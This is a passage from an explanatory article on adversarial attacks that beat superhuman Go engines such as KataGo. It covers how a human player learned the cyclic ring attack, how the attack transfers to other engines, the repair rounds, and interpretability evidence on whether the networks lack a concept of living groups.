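None of these simple programs worked well once KataGo had four visits per move, and the trained adversary's version stopped working at 32 visits. A person could learn the passing trick in a minute, but it would not work against KataGo at full strength.

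### The trained adversary against other engines

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two engines it had never played. They set the engines to a strength at which each engine won most of its games against a superhuman KataGo. The table compares the adversary's results with those of Pelrine, who learned the attack from its games.

| Engine | Trained adversary | Pelrine, without a computer |
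|---|---|---|
| KataGo, the adversary's training opponent | 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits | Won the published game at 100,000 visits |
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 (6.1%) at 40,000 visits | 6 of 9 at 4,096 visits; won the published game at 100,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 (3.5%) at 80,000 visits | No published score |
| The researchers' transformer engine | 2.5% at 512 visits | Won the published game at 65,536 visits |
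| JBXKata005 | No published score | 14 of 15 |

The adversary rarely beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but even a few wins are notable because the best human players almost never beat these engines and the adversary loses to beginners. It is very unlikely to have won by playing well.

Pelrine did much better than the adversary against Leela Zero, winning six of nine games. If he had only had the adversary's 6.1% chance of winning each game, he would have won six or more in fewer than one in 200,000 sets of nine. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Leela Zero searched about ten times as much against the adversary. But Pelrine also won when Leela Zero used 100,000 visits, though the number of attempts is unknown.

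Besides the wins over FineArt and Sai, Wang and colleagues report that other people have reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* also lists Golaxy, a commercial engine, as vulnerable.

### Why the idea transfers better than the program

The adversary plans its moves by using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. When the opponent is Leela Zero, many of these predictions are wrong, so the adversary may prepare for a reply that Leela Zero doesn't play.

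The adversary lost games even to KataGo because of wrong predictions. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and Pelrine found that it had thrown away a winning position in five of those losses. When the researchers had it simulate KataGo's search as well as its network in those five positions, it found the right move in all of them, though it needed to simulate anywhere from 10 to 100,000 visits.

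Pelrine knew that Leela Zero would rate a ring as safer than it was, and he could respond to each reply as it came, so he did not need an accurate model of the engine. He could count liberties, see when the ring was ready to capture, and use ordinary Go skill on the rest of the board. If an engine filled in its ring earlier or in a different place, he could change his moves and keep the plan.

The adversary can adapt only through more training. The researchers trained it for the equivalent of 409 days on one graphics processor to make it effective against the transformer engine. It then won 78% of its games, whereas the original version had won 2.5% with the engine at a far lower setting.

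A person's version of an exploit does not always do better than the computer's. The gift attack can also be explained in a few sentences, but Pelrine could make it work only when KataGo searched very little, while the trained adversary usually won against KataGo at 512 visits. Knowing the idea was not enough, because the moves elsewhere on the board also had to have the right value.

### Ring attacks that are harder to copy

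Some later ring attacks look easy to describe but need careful preparation. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports two that the researchers trained against their own hardened copy of KataGo.

One of them uses the bamboo joint, a Go shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. The connection is normally secure, because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner plays on the other. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring with several of these joints, then threatens to cut one. KataGo makes the obvious connecting move, and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next turn.

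A person could remember that plan, but the connecting move is fatal only if the ring is already short of liberties and KataGo has not detected this. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the repaired KataGo at 512 visits, and the win depended on a similarly harmless-looking threat. The bamboo-joint adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

The other adversary passes on its first few turns. When the adversary plays Black, KataGo could also pass and win at once on White's bonus points, but a setting prevents this. With the setting off, the attack no longer works for Black. Anyone can copy the passes but would then have to trap a ring after giving KataGo several free moves. This adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

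The verdicts below are rough, and the cyclic attack's row refers to engines from before the repairs.

| Exploit | Fits a few sentences | Survives inexact play | Reachable from many positions | Works on other programs | Human speed and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passing trick | Yes | Yes | Yes | On an older KataGo without search; unknown on other engines | Yes |
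| Added stones | No | No | No | Yes, with new stones for each engine | No |
| Gift attack | Yes | No | With preparation | Unknown | Only against very little search |
| Local best response | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of the tests matter more than others. An exploit is useless if nobody can reach it in a real game, however simple it is, but a player who only ever faces one program loses nothing if the exploit fails against others.

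### Recent studies of what people learn from machines

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured which machine-found exploits people could learn. Some related experiments provide evidence about individual tests.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares how college students and language-model agents play games whose rules neither group knew, with 21 to 30 students per game. The best students did better than the agents when success required finding a new strategy, but worse when it required long sequences of actions or precise calculation. After a poor attempt, students set a new personal best on the next try 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The students also varied their actions more from one attempt to the next.

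This fits the Go results, in which Pelrine adapted a general idea to new engines but could not reproduce the finely balanced gift attack. But the comparison of scores used only the best few students in each game, so it does not show what a typical player could do. In one game, some students tested less or stopped testing in later attempts, perhaps because of the effort. A player who needs more than 20 attempts to make an exploit work has to be more persistent than those students were.

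Other researchers are trying to get computers to produce strategies that a person can read. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) presents a method that learns chess strategies as explicit procedures, which are meant to help players understand and improve. The learned strategies resembled a human beginner's play more closely than a random baseline did. They fall well short of a plan for beating an engine, but a similar method might one day turn an adversary's games into the kind of instructions that Pelrine had to work out for himself.

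*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (2025) tests more directly whether people can learn a machine's strategy. The obvious approach to the task was to take the best immediate reward, but accepting losses to get larger gains worked better. The algorithms found the obvious approach first and the better one later in training.

The researchers ran 30 populations of players, some with three machine players in the first generation. Later players learned from earlier ones without knowing which were machines. The researchers checked whether people's moves matched the machine's and whether people could describe the strategy in writing, which is close to testing whether they can state an exploit in a few sentences. They report that the machines' discovery spread among people and persisted. But they had used pilot studies to make the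 best strategy hard to discover but feasible to learn, so the result does not show how many machine discoveries people could learn in games that haven't been adjusted this way.

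## What a learnable exploit shows about the machine's competence

A person can learn the cyclic attack only because KataGo makes the same kind of mistake in very many positions. In the LessWrong thread on the attack, originally titled *Go has been un-solved*, one commenter imagined a different kind of adversary. It would play reasonable-looking moves, KataGo would answer them slightly wrongly, and it would win without anyone being able to point to a strategy. A person could not have copied that adversary's play by hand.

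People who agree that the mistake is consistent still disagree about what it shows. Some hold that KataGo never learned what makes a group live. Others think it judges groups extremely well but has a gap that training can close. Still others argue that any player who never changes, human or machine, will lose to an opponent who studies them for long enough.

### The case that KataGo lacks the concept

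The two-eye rule applies to groups of any shape, so a beginner who knows it can use it on the first ring they see. KataGo trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor and still rated dying rings as safe. One explanation is that it learned patterns that usually go with living groups, and a large ring can have those patterns and die anyway.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that leading engines "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn", even after training on many examples in which the feature decides the game. Pelrine, who co-wrote the paper and helped develop the attack, told the Financial Times, according to Vice, that KataGo missed the danger when the ring was almost surrounded, which he thought a person would easily have spotted.

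Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and another of the attack's co-authors, told the same newspaper that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". In *David beats Go-liath*, the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus quotes Russell and says he himself had long wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go". Marcus takes Pelrine's wins as a reminder that nobody can be sure such systems will generalize to new situations.

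Russell's remark is about the word "superhuman" and Marcus's is about deep learning in general, so neither explains what KataGo uses instead of the concept. Whatever it uses works better than human judgement in nearly every ordinary position. The beginner's rule also needs amending, because a ring can survive with eyes that would not count elsewhere.

### The case for a local gap

David Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks the networks learned a way of judging groups that gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, and that self-play offered almost no reward for learning a more general one. He reports in *Go has been un-solved* that two months of extra training on ring positions greatly changed KataGo's evaluations of many of them, and that the evaluations were still improving with each new network.

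In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Wu calls strong Go engines "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the research on the attack, told the magazine that his team had started saying "typically superhuman". The engines' average strength is not in dispute, and Lantz describes how the world's best player needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026.

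However, Wu does not credit the networks with a clean concept of life. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, he mentions positions in which Leela Zero could not tell that a large group was one move from capture. He concludes that such networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" that almost always work, which is close to saying that they learned patterns that usually go with life. Wu and the critics differ mainly on how widely the heuristics apply and whether more examples can fix the failures.

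### The case that any frozen player would lose

If an engine always plays White and always gives the same reply in the same position, in a game without draws, then either it beats every possible sequence of Black moves or some sequence beats it. An opponent who finds a winning sequence can win with it every time. Randomness makes an imperfect engine harder to exploit, but some plan will still beat it more often than that plan would beat a perfect player. Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo must have had weak spots, since nobody can compute perfect play in a game as complex as Go.

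A person who forgot every game would also keep falling for the same trick. People remember their games, so a trick that works on a grandmaster on Monday may fail on Tuesday. The LessWrong post's author defended Pelrine's wins on similar grounds, comparing the adversary to the computer help that chess players use to prepare: "You win games of chess, or go, by knowing things your opponent doesn't."

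The fixed-player argument correctly shows that a losing line exists, but not that anyone could find it or that it would be short enough to remember. An engine's only flaw could take 200 exact moves to reach. The post's author defended the wins but did not expect Magnus Carlsen to have any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit the way the cyclic adversary exploits KataGo. The author thought only super-grandmasters could profit from whatever pattern a computer found in his play. The adversary loses to amateurs, so the argument cannot by itself explain why it beats KataGo.

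### Do repairs carry over to new kinds of ring?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that training could remove. Or it might have an endless supply of errors, so that someone could always train a new adversary no matter how many errors the developers fixed.

So far, repairs have worked well against the attacks that prompted them but badly against new ones. After further training, the original adversary used only a slight variation of its old strategy to bring its win rate against a repaired KataGo from zero back up to 92%. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that this training took 8% as much computing as the repair.

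The nine rounds of attack and defence that the researchers ran on their own copy of KataGo are more revealing. With at least 16 visits per move, each new version of the engine usually beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. A commenter on LessWrong had predicted that the contest might instead go in circles, with the engine forgetting how to defend against rings in the top left corner once the adversary moved to the top right. But the engine did not extend what it had learned to the next variation, though people find the variations much alike.

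This supports the view that KataGo lacks the concept, since somebody who knows why one ring died can usually see why the next one is in danger. In a comment under the researchers' post *Beyond the Board*, Wu answers that the number of possible ring fights is enormous. Rings differ in size, in whether they have a large eye, a small one or none, in whether the group inside is alive, dead or unsettled, and in how many liberties each group has. Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, and some remain difficult for professionals who have studied them all their lives. Self-play covers ordinary races reasonably well but ring fights hardly at all, and too little of what the network learns from ordinary races carries over to ring fights.

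Wu accepts that KataGo still has many flaws, some in cases that people consider simple. He explains why it needs separate practice with rings of stones, but a player with a general idea of life and death would need much less of it.

Wu could still be right if each repair means the next attack takes more computing, because KataGo may eventually become impractical to exploit even if it never learns a general rule. The original adversary took about 2,200 days of computing on one graphics processor. Retraining it against the repaired KataGo of May 2023 took about 1,150 more, and Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more computing than it had against the unrepaired engine. But the adversary that the researchers trained against their hardened copy won more than 60% of its games at 256 visits after only 500 days of computing, less than the original had needed to learn to beat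 the unrepaired KataGo. High search settings were harder to attack, partly because the training games themselves took more computing.

### Does more search remove the mistake?

Wu describes the weakness behind the gift attack as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, so a modest search usually finds the problem. He found that the network's raw predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the rule on repeated positions, although that rule decides who wins. He suspects that the network learned too broad a lesson from normal games, where the same shape comes up fairly often but a different order of moves makes it harmless.

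Search also helps against the cyclic attack, but much less, since the original adversary won most of its games even against KataGo at ten million visits. In principle, a tree search finds the right move if it runs long enough, but that is of little use in a timed game.

These results show how the two attacks differ more clearly than they show which explanation is right. Even if the network lacks a concept, search can make up for it by playing the position out until the ring is captured. An amateur who sees that a ring is short of liberties does not need to play it out. So the network may still lack the concept when a search finds the defence, and a failed search shows only that the misjudgement extends through a long sequence of moves.

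### Do engines trained separately share it?

The independently trained engines Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all misjudged rings as badly as KataGo when Wu tested them, and the transformer engine also lost to the attack. The original adversary rarely beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, but Wu thinks the attack can fail against engines that share the misjudgement, because engines have different habits in the moves leading up to it.

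The fixed-player argument predicts that each engine has some weakness, but not that they all have the same one. If independent training runs end in the same error, the error probably has a common cause. The researchers suspect self-play, though *Beyond the Board* also mentions the strategy of Go itself as a possible cause.

This evidence is harder to use for choosing between a missing concept and a local gap. Wu's explanation predicts a shared error because rings are rare in every engine's self-play games. The view that self-play teaches patterns rather than reasons also predicts a shared error. The result rules out only the mildest version of the local gap, in which KataGo happened to pick up a quirk in training.

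### Do people have comparable blind spots?

People make mistakes as large as KataGo's. In 2006, while he was world champion, Kramnik overlooked that Fritz could checkmate him in one move. But Fritz had no way to make him repeat the mistake, so it was not a weakness that an opponent could learn to exploit.

The usual way of comparing people and engines also favours people. Under one definition in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, an engine is robust if nobody can lead it into a game-losing blunder that a person would not commit. The ring mistake therefore counts against KataGo, but the many mistakes that people make and KataGo doesn't are ignored. Plenty of human errors would be just as baffling by an engine's standards. In the forum discussion of the attack, RobertJasiek wrote that "human understanding has gaps" and that AI understanding has gaps too, possibly different ones.

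Rings give a partial test, because people also see few of them. Wu estimates that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and is usually news in the Go world. Yet Pelrine's team could explain the defence to novices, so people seem to need fewer examples than the networks, though they also get an explanation in words, which KataGo can't use. Wu doesn't say how well the professionals in those rare games judged their rings.

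Pelrine beat the repaired KataGo at 512 visits only after he disguised his last threat as an ordinary, valuable capture. People can also overlook a second purpose behind a natural-looking move, and *Positional adversarial training* comments that "an inhuman weakness may have a surprisingly human component".

A fair comparison of people and engines would need a strong player who forgot every game and an opponent who could play that person thousands of times. Nobody has run that experiment. A commenter on LessWrong imagined something similar, a simulated Carlsen that an opponent could query millions of times, and doubted whether someone who won with its help could claim to have beaten the real Carlsen.

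### What researchers have found inside Go networks

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes by examining its internal signals, or activations. This could show directly whether KataGo has something like the concept of a living group, but they have done little of this work on Go and hardly any on rings.

The simplest method uses a probe, a small formula for predicting from the activations whether a concept applies to a position. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) started from 10,000 games with written commentary and applied probes to two Go policy networks that differed in design and training. The probes could predict simple patterns of stones from the networks' early layers, but they predicted the ideas behind words in the commentary best from the later layers. This shows that the networks contain information about human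 Go concepts, but a probe can find information that a network never uses to choose a move.

The researchers who studied Leela Zero used a stronger test, altering particular parts of the network's calculation to see whether its judgement of a ladder changed. One channel, a map of the board that the network passes from layer to layer, mattered far more than any other. The ladder information appeared there almost as early in the network as it could, given how slowly information travels between neighbouring points. So a Go network can contain a compact, working representation of something players have a name for. The researchers chose Leela Zero partly because KataGo receives ladders as part of its input, which would have made the question uninteresting. In the LessWrong thread, one of them adds that another group had looked at liberty counting and had not got very far.

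KataGo also receives some facts about life and death from ordinary code. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced it, the input marks every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, and every area that is safe even if its owner passes for the rest of the game. The network has to judge the status of all other groups and areas itself. When a ring of stones is down to three liberties, KataGo has the exact count, yet Wang and colleagues found that its estimated chance of winning often stayed above 99% until one move before the capture.

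That would fit Wu's suggestion about Leela Zero that researchers should look at how networks count eyes before they look at liberties. A group with many liberties may still die, but in nearly all training games a group with two or more eyes survives no matter what surrounds it. If the network counts one eye several times as the signal travels around the ring, it should rate the ring as permanently alive and give little weight to its liberties.

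Wu has some indirect evidence of how such signals spread. KataGo predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, and he used these ownership maps to see which groups it predicted would survive. Years before the attack, he trained small networks with too few layers to carry information across the whole board. They rated stones near the eyes of a large group as definitely alive, but not more distant stones in the same chain. Under the rules, a connected chain lives or dies as a unit, so these networks were passing a signal from stone to stone without applying the rule to the whole chain. The small networks were weak by design, and KataGo's full network does not have this limit.

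Wang and colleagues published the only study of how KataGo processes the ring itself. They compared the network's activations in pairs of positions that were almost identical except that one had a closed ring and the other a broken one. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. They then gave the closed-ring position to a KataGo network from after the repairs. Its activations in those channels differed from the earlier network's in much the same way as when the ring was broken.

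Something in the network responds to rings, but this may not contradict the claim that engines fail to represent them. The unrepaired network gave the two positions very different evaluations, so its activations had to differ somewhere, and the difference may be the miscount itself. The effect of the repair is more informative, because the repair seems to have acted on a small, identifiable part of the calculation, as one would expect if the gap were local. However, this finding covers only positions that the repaired network handles correctly, not the variants that still fool it.

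Neural networks can also evaluate shape differently from professional players. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) divides a value network's estimate into contributions from small combinations of stones and shows them to professionals. Some contributions made sense to the players, such as a low value for a stone that had wasted a move. Others baffled them, including two combinations that shared two of their three stones but favoured opposite sides. The network may have been wrong in these cases, or it may have learned something that the professionals had not.

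Two papers address related questions but do not answer this one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses the same kinds of tests to study how a chess network represents future positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's ownership maps to measure how strongly the fate of one group depends on its neighbours. KataGo underestimates this dependence in a ring, and the method relies on KataGo's predictions, so it would probably repeat the error.

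### What would decide between a missing concept and a local gap

An adversary's win rate is a poor guide to an engine's competence, because the adversary needs to find only one weakness that the last repair missed. A better test would train an engine on some kinds of ring and measure how well it judges others.

Three of the features on Wu's list would be enough for a first experiment. The ring can have a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring can be racing against an outside group, trying to make eyes, or both. These options combine into 27 kinds of position. The researchers would train KataGo on nine and test it on the other 18. If errors fell about as much on the 18 as on the nine, KataGo would have had a local gap that a few examples could close. If they fell only on the nine, KataGo would be learning cases one at a time, as it would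 if it lacked the concept.

The test needs correct answers that don't come from another engine with the same weakness. Exact solvers can supply them for some positions, because they prove a result with a full tree of replies to every attack. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems that such solvers have solved on the full-sized board. The solvers save work by searching only the part of the board that can affect the group. A large ring with several neighbours may still be too big for them, so the first tests would probably need small, enclosed rings.

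In a second test, researchers would search inside the network for a signal that tracks how many eyes a group has and check whether it is too high in rings. They would then set it to the correct value and see what the engine does. If one correction fixed the evaluation for all 27 kinds, KataGo would have a working idea of what makes a group live but would be applying it to a wrong eye count. If each kind needed its own correction, or no such signal existed, Marcus's doubts would look much stronger.

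A recent method could make this test harder to pass by luck. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attackers that choose legal moves to expose a flaw in a model's internal picture of the board. One attacker picks the move that makes a probe's reading of the position most wrong. The same search, with a probe for eyes instead of the board, could look for rings that a repaired KataGo still miscounts, without having to beat it.
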